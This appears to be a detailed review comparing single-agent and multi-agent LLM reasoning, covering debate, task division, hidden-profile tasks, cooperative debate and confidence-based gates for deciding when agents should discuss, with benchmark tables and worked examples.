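Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a single agent can use extra computation to think longer instead of producing more answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and several kinds of groups the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require connecting several facts.

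In the debates, two agents answered independently and criticised each other's answers, and an aggregator wrote the final answer. A second kind of group split the question into steps that agents solved in sequence, and a third split it into subtasks that agents solved in parallel. In the fourth kind, several agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and both benchmarks.

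| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

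The single agent had the highest average at every limit except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. With the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored 47.0 per cent on MuSiQue, compared with 41.9 for the single agent with 5,000 tokens. The single agent's score rose to 45.5 with a longer prompt that told it to start by considering different interpretations, so much of the gap came from how the agent used its tokens.

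The systems didn't have to use their full token budgets. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the sequential group did. Tran and Kiela also didn't count prompts towards the budget, so agents in a group could read each other's messages without using any of it. Both differences favour the groups, which makes the single agent's results more impressive.

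Tran and Kiela's explanation starts from information theory. A message that one agent writes for another is a function of the first agent's context, so it can't contain more information about the right answer than that context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models use their context imperfectly, so a group might do better by filtering it. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent stayed ahead when the context was mildly damaged, but the sequential group overtook it when 70 per cent of the tokens were replaced with random ones.

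The item counts also show that a group can lose answers without debate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the sequential group was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final response. Tran and Kiela found that the group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did, which sometimes led it to the answer and sometimes away from it.

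### Agents that act and use tools

People use agents for more than answering questions with short answers. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks where agents browse the web, analyse finances, plan, write software or do office work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group and gave every system the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

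The single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a group would help. In the earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent scored above about 45 per cent. The published version reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 per cent of validation configurations on two programming benchmarks. They recommend it as a practical rule for choosing a system, not as a universal law.

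The threshold applies to a benchmark's average score, which doesn't show how many tasks an agent solves consistently. The single agent's score is also the baseline for the group's gain, so regression to the mean could produce part of the pattern. The full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

The results depended heavily on the structure of the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent in relative terms, so a score of 30 would become about 54. On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with one another scored 9.2 per cent higher. On planning tasks in which each step limits the next, every kind of group scored lower than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

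### From easy questions to the value of multi-agent systems

It is tempting to conclude from all this that multi-agent systems aren't worth having. Starting from the losses on easy questions, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Discussion can't raise accuracy on questions that one agent always gets right, and it sometimes loses those answers.
2. The losses on easy questions outweigh the gains on harder ones.
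3. One agent with the same computation does at least as well overall.
4. What is true of agents discussing one question is also true of other systems with several agents.

The claim about easy questions holds for gains, but losses are probably rare on questions that an agent almost always solves.

Whether losses outweigh gains depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 80 per cent of a test's questions are easy and discussion lowers the score on them by half a point. That lowers the overall score by 0.4 points, which a gain of 2 points on the other 20 per cent would offset. On Li and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, debates corrected about three wrong majorities for every right one they overturned.

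The argument against discussion depends mostly on the claim that one agent given the same computation is just as accurate. If that is true, discussion is a poor use of computation even when it gains more right answers than it loses. The evidence is fairly good for copies of small models answering short questions. It is weaker for stronger models given a lot of computation, where Tran and Kiela found averages less than a point apart, and Zhu and colleagues' trained agents may be an exception. Even where the average difference is small, discussion could still be the better use of computation for particular kinds of question.

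Even if the first three premises were true, they would count only against discussion in which every agent answers the same question. Many multi-agent systems instead use a *division of labour*, in which each agent does a different part of the work. For example, to assess a company, one agent could read its accounts, another could research its competitors and a third could combine their findings.

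If one agent always completes the whole task correctly, dividing the work among several agents can't make the result more accurate, but it may make it faster or allow cheaper models to do some of the parts. Because each agent works on a different part, none can give up a right answer to agree with the others. They can still pass on mistakes. If a result depends on five parts and each is right 98 per cent of the time, all five are right only about 90 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their outputs, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked them.

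The premise about losses and gains rests on counts of answers changed during discussion, so it doesn't apply to a system in which agents never discuss a shared answer. The premise about equal computation can still be tested there, but the single agent needs another way to use its budget, because it can't take the most common of several long reports. That premise fails on Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, where the group did much better on the same budget, and holds on their planning tasks.

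The last premise, that all multi-agent systems behave like discussions, is therefore false, but dividing the work isn't always better than discussing it. With 10,000 thinking tokens in Tran and Kiela's experiment, agents that solved subtasks in parallel averaged 39.9 per cent, compared with 42.0 for debate and 42.6 for the single agent. The questions required models to connect one fact to the next, so the questions are hard to split into parts that agents can solve separately.

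## Which tasks gain from discussion and which lose

The best argument for discussion is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If one agent in five solves a hard problem, a vote will discard its answer, but in a discussion the other four can follow its working, see that it is right and change their minds. This requires at least one agent to produce the right answer, or an essential part of it, and the others to recognise it. Tasks differ greatly in both respects, so the same procedure can help on some and hurt on others.

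### Finding errors and planning repairs

Discussion had opposite effects on the two tasks in the data-cleaning experiment by Parmar and colleagues, the source of the debate benefit condition. One task was to list the faulty cells in each of 100 public tables with planted errors, such as typing mistakes and missing values. The other was to plan the steps for cleaning a table. In both, a critic could challenge the generator model's work for up to three rounds.

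The score for finding errors was F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged cells that are wrong) and *recall* (the share of wrong cells that the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a table has 20 wrong cells and a model flags 10 cells, 5 of them correctly, the model's precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33. The planning score was again the share of steps that operated on columns that existed in the table.

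| Model | Finding errors, F1: single → debate | Planning, valid steps: single → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 → 0.465 | 87.1% → 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 → 0.388 | 79.6% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 → 0.226 | 91.2% → 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 → 0.219 | 80.0% → 64.5% |

Claude's gain from debate in finding errors is far too large to be chance, since debate did better on 80 of the 100 tables. Recall rose from 0.172 to 0.441, so the critic did more than remove false alarms. A vote among five independent answers scored only 0.176, because the samples missed the same cells. The vote used less than half as many tokens as the debate, but increasing the samples from three to five hadn't helped. Parmar and colleagues don't report a control in which the generator revised its list of errors without a critic.

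Gemini's gain was mostly due to formatting. Working alone, it scored zero on 87 tables because the software couldn't read its output. Stricter formatting instructions raised its single-agent F1 to 0.374, which left debate only 0.014 ahead. Claude's gain was also smaller in other tests. In a later run where the single agent scored 0.301, three versions of the critic added between 0.12 and 0.19, and on 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows, debate added 0.10.

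The four planning losses, from 1.6 to 15.5 points, are weaker evidence. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Gemini figure rests on 20 tasks. If debate had no effect, all four results would be losses by chance one time in sixteen. Claude's plans cleaned the data about equally well with and without debate (89.9 and 89.4 per cent of cells correct). The program that carried out the plans skipped any step it couldn't perform, so a step for a missing column lowered the planning score without damaging the table.

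### How objections spoil good work

Transcripts of 50 planning tasks suggest why the critic did harm. It had been told to challenge every claim, and it raised an average of 23.5 objections per task. The generator accepted 95.3 per cent of them, and just over half of the steps it added as a result had no basis in the data.

The generator's plans covered about 79 per cent of the columns that needed cleaning with or without debate, so it mostly kept its good steps. But with debate, the share of targeted columns that needed cleaning fell from 46 to 35 per cent. This loss differs from abandoning a right answer, since a plan can keep all its correct steps and still get worse by adding unnecessary ones.

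On questions with a single answer, a false objection can lead agents to drop the right answer entirely. When Claude had to fill in missing values, debate changed seven of 50 answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.07 for that split, so it could be due to chance. In a larger test with 200 questions, debate lost 1.5 to 10.5 points under all six versions of the critic's instructions. The worst version told the critic to check that a proposed value already appeared in the table. That check is sensible for finding errors, but it suits missing values poorly and led the critic to reject 66 per cent of valid answers.

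The clearest loss came when the task was to give one overall description of a table, which Claude did well alone. Accuracy fell from 92 to 77 per cent with debate. If each of the 100 tables counted once, debate could have corrected at most eight wrong answers, so it must have turned between 15 and 23 right answers wrong. Even the most balanced split, eight corrected and 23 made wrong, has a p-value of about 0.01.

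By contrast, debate raised Claude's F1 from 0.206 to 0.467 on a task in which it listed many separate repairs. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the critic helps when it can check each part of the output against the source. This explanation fits their results better than a distinction between tasks that involve finding errors and tasks that involve writing something new.

### A critic that runs code

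If the critic does harm because it can't check its objections, better tools should help. Parmar and colleagues let the critic write and run short Python programs on the table. In another version, they also told the generator to act only on objections that cited specific evidence from the data.

| Who checks Claude's plan | Runs code | Evidence required | Valid steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
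| Nobody | | | 81.4% | |
| The agent itself | Yes | No | 80.1% | −1.3 |
| A critic | No | No | 74.3% | −7.0 |
| A critic | Yes | No | 81.7% | +0.3 |
| A critic | Yes | Yes | 86.7% | +5.3 |

Only the changes of −7.0 and +5.3 points were statistically significant. Running code removed the harm, and adding the evidence rule produced a gain. The rule alone was less effective. In a separate test with critics that couldn't run code, the best combination gained 2.7 points, which was not significant.

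Parmar and colleagues argue that self-checking fails because an agent judges its own work about as accurately as it produces it, while a critic challenges claims that the author would leave alone. They say the experiment proves a separate critic is essential. But the self-checking agent apparently had no evidence rule, so the winning version had both a separate critic and a rule that the self-checking agent lacked. When both versions could run code and neither had the rule, the one with the critic scored only 1.6 points higher. Telling the self-checking agent to change its plan only on cited evidence would be a fairer test.

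The gain is also less impressive because a few lines of code could raise the score on this measure to 100 per cent, without a critic, by deleting every step that names a missing column.

### One right answer or an average of many

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) sort group tasks by how members' contributions combine, using a scheme that the psychologist Ivan Steiner published in 1972. In a *disjunctive* task, such as a maths problem, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others recognise it. In a *compensatory* task, such as guessing the weight of an ox, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors may cancel.

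The experiments used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. Agents answered independently, then revised their answers twice after reading their peers' responses. The table shows averages for teams of five. For the estimation problems, the team's answer is an average of the five estimates and counts as right if it is within a factor of ten of the reference answer.

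| Task | Team's first answer | At least one agent right at first | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34.1% | 43.3% | 61.9% |
| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 18.7% | 23.2% | 32.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 31.3% | 38.0% | 39.7% |
| MMLU-Hard (knowledge) | 52.9% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.5% | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| Estimation problems | 32.9% | 46.4% | 32.6% |

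GSM8K accuracy nearly doubled, and most of the gain must have come from right answers the agents found while revising, rather than from spreading an answer that one of them already had. At least one agent had the right answer at first on only 43.3 per cent of the problems, and the final score was 18.6 points higher than that.

The prompt told agents to give their answer before their reasoning, so many committed to a number before working it out. In the revision, they could read their own working and correct the number. The gain was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6). Two models that reason before answering, regardless of the prompt, gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points on average across the five mathematics, knowledge and science benchmarks, compared with 20.9 for the model that gained most.

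One published transcript shows both self-correction and correction by a peer. The problem asks how many logs a homeowner must burn to keep the pipes from freezing, which happens below 32 degrees. The outdoor temperature is 45 degrees by day and falls by 33 at night, and each log warms the house by 5 degrees. Two agents answered 6, but one then calculated in its explanation that the house had to warm from 12 to 32 degrees, which takes four logs. The other divided 12 by 5. After the exchange, both answered 4. The agent with the right calculation could probably have corrected itself alone, but the other seems to have needed its peer.

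Separating the two effects requires a control in which agents revise alone, which Fortuna and Bertalanič acknowledge they lack. Giving a single agent five times as many tokens raised its GSM8K score by 12.4 points, so at least part of the gain doesn't depend on peers. Their earlier paper, *The Cost of Consensus*, included the control and found that agents did at least as well on GSM-Hard when revising alone as when discussing.

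On estimation problems, neither averaging nor revision helped much. Averaging cancels errors that vary between answers, but it leaves an error that all the answers share. If b is the shared error on a question and σ² is the variance between answers, the expected squared error of an average of N answers is

b² + σ²/N

with errors measured in powers of ten. The shared part made up about 87 per cent of the squared error of a single answer, so even an infinite number of copies could remove only 13 per cent. Five answers from five different models did better. They reduced the typical size of the error by 26 per cent relative to the average member, without any discussion, because the models' shared errors partly cancelled.

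Revision changed the share of acceptable estimates by less than one percentage point at every team size. On 57 per cent of the problems, at least one of 30 agents came within a factor of ten of the right answer, but an estimate gives the other agents little to check. In one debate, five agents estimated the length of a line of everyone in Australia holding hands. Four gave a figure about ten times too small. The fifth was close, but in the last round it divided its result by ten to match the majority, despite instructions that consensus was not the goal.

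The comparison between kinds of task is imperfect. The estimation prompts, unlike those for the other tasks, instructed agents to change an answer only to fix a concrete error in their own work. Some reference answers were also implausible, such as 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors. However, the pattern remained the same after the 144 most doubtful of the 529 problems were removed.

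### When messages can contain new information

Copies of a model that read the same question all have the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can't add information about the answer in that case. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that every agent sees, and X₁ to X_K the evidence that only agents 1 to K see. The expression I(Y; X | S) measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows S. If H is the full transcript of the discussion, then

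I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0 implies I(Y; H | S) = 0

The proof uses the same principle as Tran and Kiela's argument about messages between agents. Agents construct the transcript from the evidence and from random choices unrelated to Y, so it can't contain more information about Y than the evidence does, and a perfect reasoner who has the evidence would gain nothing from reading it.

Real models are not perfect reasoners, so they can still benefit from more reasoning. Discussion is one way to provide it, but the theorem doesn't show whether it works better or worse than voting or longer thinking given the same amount of compute.

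If agents hold different evidence, they may have to combine all of it. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the coins doesn't help an agent work out the answer, so it needs to know all three. The agents could get the right answer every time by telling each other what they saw, which a vote without discussion couldn't guarantee.

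### Groups that fail to pool their evidence

Psychologists test this ability with *hidden profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts known only to individuals reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make two towns look well prepared and report a mudslide on the trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two have facts about a truck and a fire that rule out the tunnel to the second town. The right choice is the hill, which can also be reached by a driveway.

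Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent. This gap measures the accuracy lost by splitting the evidence, not harm from discussion. The change in accuracy from before to after discussion ranged from a loss of 0.4 points for GPT-5-Nano to a gain of 45.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose groups reached 67.1 per cent.

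Li and colleagues then varied the procedure with GPT-4.1 on three tasks to find out where the groups went wrong.

| Procedure | Right after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Instructions to share all information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has to dissent | 49.2% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
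| Every agent has to disclose all its facts first | 96.7% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but often failed to mention the ones they held. A summary didn't help because it could repeat only what someone had already disclosed. With full disclosure, the groups did better than a single agent that had all the facts from the start (73.3 per cent). This may be a real benefit of discussion, although three tasks are too few to establish it.

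The benchmark's construction favours a large gap for GPT-4.1. That model wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which it scored at least 80 per cent with all the facts and at most 20 per cent with split facts before any discussion. They didn't select tasks by how the discussions ended, so the selection doesn't explain the failure to share facts. Human groups also fail in this way. On the same three tasks, discussion raised their score from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent.

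Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B was also a hidden profile task. Each of its 200 questions had four candidates. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each agent also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one.

| Procedure | Right | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 5 agents with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
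| Vote among 30 answers with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate did much better than a vote that used similar compute, because more votes only strengthened the majority for the wrong candidate. But random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Debate also did worse than the control with unrelated messages, so the experiment doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6 per cent of the debates. A stronger model might share more, as Gemini did on HiddenBench.

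Agents that hold different evidence can therefore gain from discussion, but they do not always. If a designer can give all the evidence to one agent, the results of both experiments support doing so. If not, the HiddenBench results suggest having the agents share their facts before they argue about the answer.

### Competing, agreeing or cooperating

Agents might share more if the instructions gave them a better goal. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) blame the incentives in two common forms of debate. In *competitive debate*, two agents defend opposite answers and try to convince a judge. In *consensus-seeking debate*, the agents revise their answers towards agreement, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues.

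The argument uses game theory. A competitive debater gains by winning, even when it is wrong. If the judge expects empty rhetoric and ignores it, neither debater has a reason to offer anything better, so the messages may contain no information. Agents that seek consensus have a reason to drop disagreements, including ones that would have changed the verdict. If each agent instead gained by adding true information, a perfect judge could only benefit from reading the exchange.

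The theory ranks cooperative debate first and competitive debate last, but it assumes that agents settle into the behaviour that is worst for the judge in competitive debate and best for the judge in the other two formats. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate can be informative in practice. Language models receive instructions rather than payoffs, so only experiments can show whether the wording of those instructions changes what the models do.

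In cooperative debate, the prompt asks two agents based on different models to supply evidence that the other has missed and to accept the other's correct points. They have to quote their evidence, and a program checks the quotations for an exact match. They also have to look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. A judge then reads the exchange and decides. The debate takes place only if the agents' first answers differ. Even without this rule, cooperative debate did better than competitive debate with it.

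The main test was to say whether a response from GPT-4 contained an error. The score was F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table shows averages over three kinds of response and ten runs, multiplied by 100. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Cooperative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
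|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Cooperative debate gained 2.6 and 2.1 points over the better model when the two models were about equally good. In the two pairs that included Mistral, which scored only 62.4 alone, it lost 1.5 points in one and gained 2.5 in the other. The ICML 2026 abstract of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* reports a gain of up to 10 points over earlier forms of debate. In these ten runs, the gain was 12 to 37 points over competitive debate but only 0.6 to 2.6 over consensus-seeking debate, the stronger of the two.

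F2 also hides much of the harm that matters here, calling a correct response faulty. If 60 per cent of the responses had errors, a judge that called every response faulty would score 88 on F2, more than any average in the table. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama on maths problems, cooperative debate scored 90.1 on F2 and 78.4 on F1. Those scores imply that it caught every error but that about a third of the responses it called faulty were correct. Its average F1 in that run, which penalises such mistakes more, was only 1.4 points higher than the better single model's.

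The gain doesn't seem to come only from extra computation, since cooperative debate also beat repeated sampling from one model with a similar number of tokens. But a single agent could also quote its evidence, look for weaknesses in its own claims and revise. The main comparisons don't include such an agent, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on having another agent.

Most of the evidence also comes from yes-or-no judgements, where a quotation can often show which answer is right. Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated sampling from Qwen alone scored 90.4 to 91.4 per cent, depending on the number of calls. Cooperative debate scored 90.0 to 90.6, and consensus-seeking debate scored 87.8 to 88.0. On these fairly easy problems, cooperative debate avoided most of the loss from seeking consensus but did no better than Qwen alone.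 On the much harder AIME problems, cooperative debate with 16 calls scored 20 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for Qwen alone, a difference of two problems out of 30.

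## Holding a discussion only when a question seems to need it

A discussion takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and on most questions there is no mistake to correct. A practical alternative is to answer without discussion first and to discuss only if some signal suggests that the answer may be wrong. This kind of rule, a *gate*, can save more than half the computation that debate uses. But a gate that relies on a model's own uncertainty won't trigger a discussion when the model gets a question wrong without showing any uncertainty.

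### The procedure

Most gates follow the same steps:

1. One agent answers the question, or a few agents answer it independently.
2. A program calculates a signal of doubt from the answers.
3. If the doubt is below a set threshold, the program returns the answer and stops.
4. Otherwise the agents discuss the question, and the program returns the group's answer.

If a share t of questions goes to discussion, the cost and accuracy are

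tokens = first answers and signal + t × discussion

accuracy = accuracy of first answers + errors corrected − right answers lost

where the last two terms count only the questions discussed, as shares of all questions.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) uses a gate to choose which questions agents debate. On medical exam questions, a single Gemini 2.0 Flash agent was right 76.6 per cent of the time. Debating every question corrected wrong answers on 11.9 per cent of questions and lost right answers on 6.6 per cent, for a final accuracy of 81.9 per cent. The gate sent only 13.5 per cent of questions to debate, which corrected answers on 7.1 per cent of all questions and lost right answers on 1.7 per cent, for a final accuracy of 82.0 per cent. Compared with debating every question, the gate missed 4.8 percentage points of corrections but avoided 4.9 points of losses, and it used a third of the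 tokens.

### Signals of doubt and their costs

The simplest signal that a question may need discussion is disagreement among several samples from one model, but drawing three samples takes three times the compute of a single answer before any discussion starts. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead takes one answer from each of two different models and starts a debate if the answers differ.

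A model needs only a few extra tokens to state its confidence as a number. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) proposed an early gate based on stated confidence. The number is often misleading, since Fan and colleagues found that models sometimes gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Yoa and colleagues instead calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This adds no tokens, but the service that runs the model has to reveal the probabilities.

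The gate by Fan and colleagues uses a trained classifier to combine many weak signals. The agent writes its answer, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, and a small neural network uses them to predict whether a debate is worthwhile. The method requires an extra self-critique step and a set of training questions with known answers.

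No signal for deciding when a question needs discussion is clearly the best. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared three on 50 science questions from GPQA. The rank correlation with being right was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

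### Savings against debate and against a vote

The table compares three gates against a majority vote and against debate on every question. Liu and colleagues used three samples per vote, Fan and colleagues used five, and Yoa and colleagues used seven.

| Test | Vote | Full debate | Gate | Tokens per question: vote / debate / gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, six benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B | 78.1% | 79.0% | 82.5% | 1,376 / 6,111 / 2,137 |
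| Liu and colleagues, six benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 84.9% | 87.1% | 1,824 / 6,621 / 2,816 |
| Fan and colleagues, medical exams, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 3,482 / 4,034 / 1,300 |
| Fan and colleagues, MMLU, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 3,772 / 3,348 / 1,010 |
| Yoa and colleagues, MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.4% | 74.8% | 87.2% | 5,200 / 11,800 / 1,100 |
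| Yoa and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic, GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 2,400 / 5,900 / 500 |

The gates used 57 to 92 per cent fewer tokens than full debate, with similar or better accuracy. Compared with a vote, the gates by Fan and colleagues and by Yoa and colleagues used 63 to 79 per cent fewer tokens, while the gate by Liu and colleagues used about 55 per cent more and was 1.8 to 4.4 points more accurate.

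The votes in the table may be weaker than they needed to be. Fan and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero by default, and if that applied to the vote, its five samples would have been nearly identical. None of the votes could stop early, either. In Ding's simulation, a vote that stopped once the samples agreed needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

Some first answers were also surprisingly poor. Fan and colleagues report their largest gain on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 71.3 per cent for one agent to 84.8 per cent with the gate. But a single agent with the same model scored 94.0 per cent in tests by Gao and colleagues and 95.6 per cent in tests by Liu and colleagues. Many of the errors that the gate corrected may therefore have come from the set-up, perhaps its 512-token limit, rather than from difficult problems. Similarly, a single GPT-4.1-mini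 agent scored 73.0 per cent on MATH-500 in tests by Yoa and colleagues but 87.8 per cent in tests by Liu and colleagues. The prompt used by Yoa and colleagues required a plain number, although many answers in MATH are expressions.

The method of Yoa and colleagues also changes the discussion itself. A lead agent answers, and the program checks the least certain token in the answer. If the agent's confidence in that token is below a threshold, a critic challenges the solution and the lead agent revises it. If doubt remains, another agent offers hints, and then another gives expert advice. Only the lead agent can change the answer. On MATH-500, raising the threshold increased the share of questions that GPT-4.1-mini discussed from 21 to 43 per cent and used more tokens, but accuracy stayed between 74.1 and 75.1 per cent.

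### Stopping when two models agree

*HCP-MAD*, from April 2026, has three stages. First, two different models answer the question, and the program stops if they agree. If they disagree, they read each other's reasoning for up to three rounds, under instructions to change an answer only after finding a specific error in their own work. The debate ends early if they agree, or if they have swapped answers or kept their own for two rounds in a row. On a question about the age of a phone, for example, one model answered 12 and the other 8, and each adopted the other's answer after reading its reasoning. If the debate ends without agreement, five more agents vote, two after solving the problem from scratch and three after reading a summary of the debate.

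Liu and colleagues counted how answers to MMLU questions changed under three methods. The figures are shares of all questions.

| Change | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | HCP-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 14.85% | 1.75% | 1.13% |
| Wrong to right | 6.11% | 3.93% | 6.38% |
| Right both times | 66.81% | 76.42% | 79.92% |
| Wrong both times | 12.23% | 17.90% | 12.57% |

The fall in harmful flips from 14.85 to 1.13 per cent is large, but the first number is doubtful. At that rate, ordinary debate would have ended with 72.9 per cent of answers right, but the paper's main results give 78.0 per cent for debate among Llama agents and 83.9 per cent for Qwen agents, both higher than one agent alone. A majority vote also had few harmful flips, so HCP-MAD's clearer advantage over the vote is that it corrected more errors.

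The two models agreed at once on 80.1 per cent of the MMLU questions, and 92.2 per cent of those answers were right. Together with the flip counts, these figures imply that on the disputed questions the later stages lost about 16 per cent of the right first answers and corrected about half of the wrong ones. Overall, about nine in ten right first answers avoided this risk because the models had already agreed.

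On MMLU, the gate may not have been needed to protect those answers. When Liu and colleagues made the models continue after agreeing, accuracy was 86.36 per cent instead of 86.30, a difference of one question, and token use doubled. But on 198 GPQA questions, continuing lost about five right answers overall.

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested whether debate harms confident answers. A model judged whether one statement in a student essay supported another, attacked it or had no relation to it. When the model gave its preferred label a probability of 0.70 or less, two agents argued for the two most likely labels and a judge decided. These debates improved 84 labels and worsened 48. Debating all 2,407 pairs of statements improved 249 labels and worsened 236, so among the pairs where the model's probability was above 0.70, debate improved 165 labels and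 worsened 188.

The gain on doubtful cases is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.002), but the loss on confident cases could be (p ≈ 0.24). The debates also had a stronger model as judge, and Baba and Chudziak chose the threshold using the test data. Their gate had an F1 score of 0.585, averaged over the three labels, compared with 0.578 for the stronger model alone.

### An example with 100 items

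Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model always gets 70 right, and on each of another 10 it always gives the same wrong answer. It has a 0.5 probability of getting each of the remaining 20 right, and whenever it misses a given question, it gives the same wrong answer. Three copies of the model answer each question, and the majority decides.

The copies agree on all 80 predictable questions. On an uncertain question, the chance that all three agree is 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25, so on average they agree on 5 of the 20 and disagree on 15. On average, the majority answer is right for half of the 5 and half of the 15.

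Suppose a discussion has these effects:

- When the copies disagree, a right majority is lost 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one corrected 50 per cent of the time, close to the rates for disputed questions in HCP-MAD.
- When they agree, a right answer is lost 2 per cent of the time and a wrong one corrected 5 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Discussions | Right among the 70 | Right among the 20 | Right among the 10 | Total right |
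|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never discuss | 0 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Always discuss | 100 | 68.6 | 12.3 | 0.5 | 81.4 |
| Discuss on disagreement | 15 | 70 | 12.3 | 0 | 82.3 |

The gate sends only the 15 disputed questions to discussion. Before discussion, the majority is right on 7.5 of them and wrong on 7.5. Discussion keeps 6 of the right answers and corrects 3.75 of the wrong ones, a net gain of 2.25 right answers. Discussing every question produces the same gain on the disputed ones, but it also loses 1.45 right answers on which the copies agreed and corrects only 0.6 wrong ones.

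The gate is more certain to save computation than to improve accuracy. If one discussion takes three more responses, the gate needs 345 responses in total, while always discussing needs 600. But always discussing would be slightly more accurate if it lost fewer than about 0.9 per cent of the right answers on which the copies agreed. The evidence on consistently solved items isn't precise enough to show whether real systems lose more or less than that.

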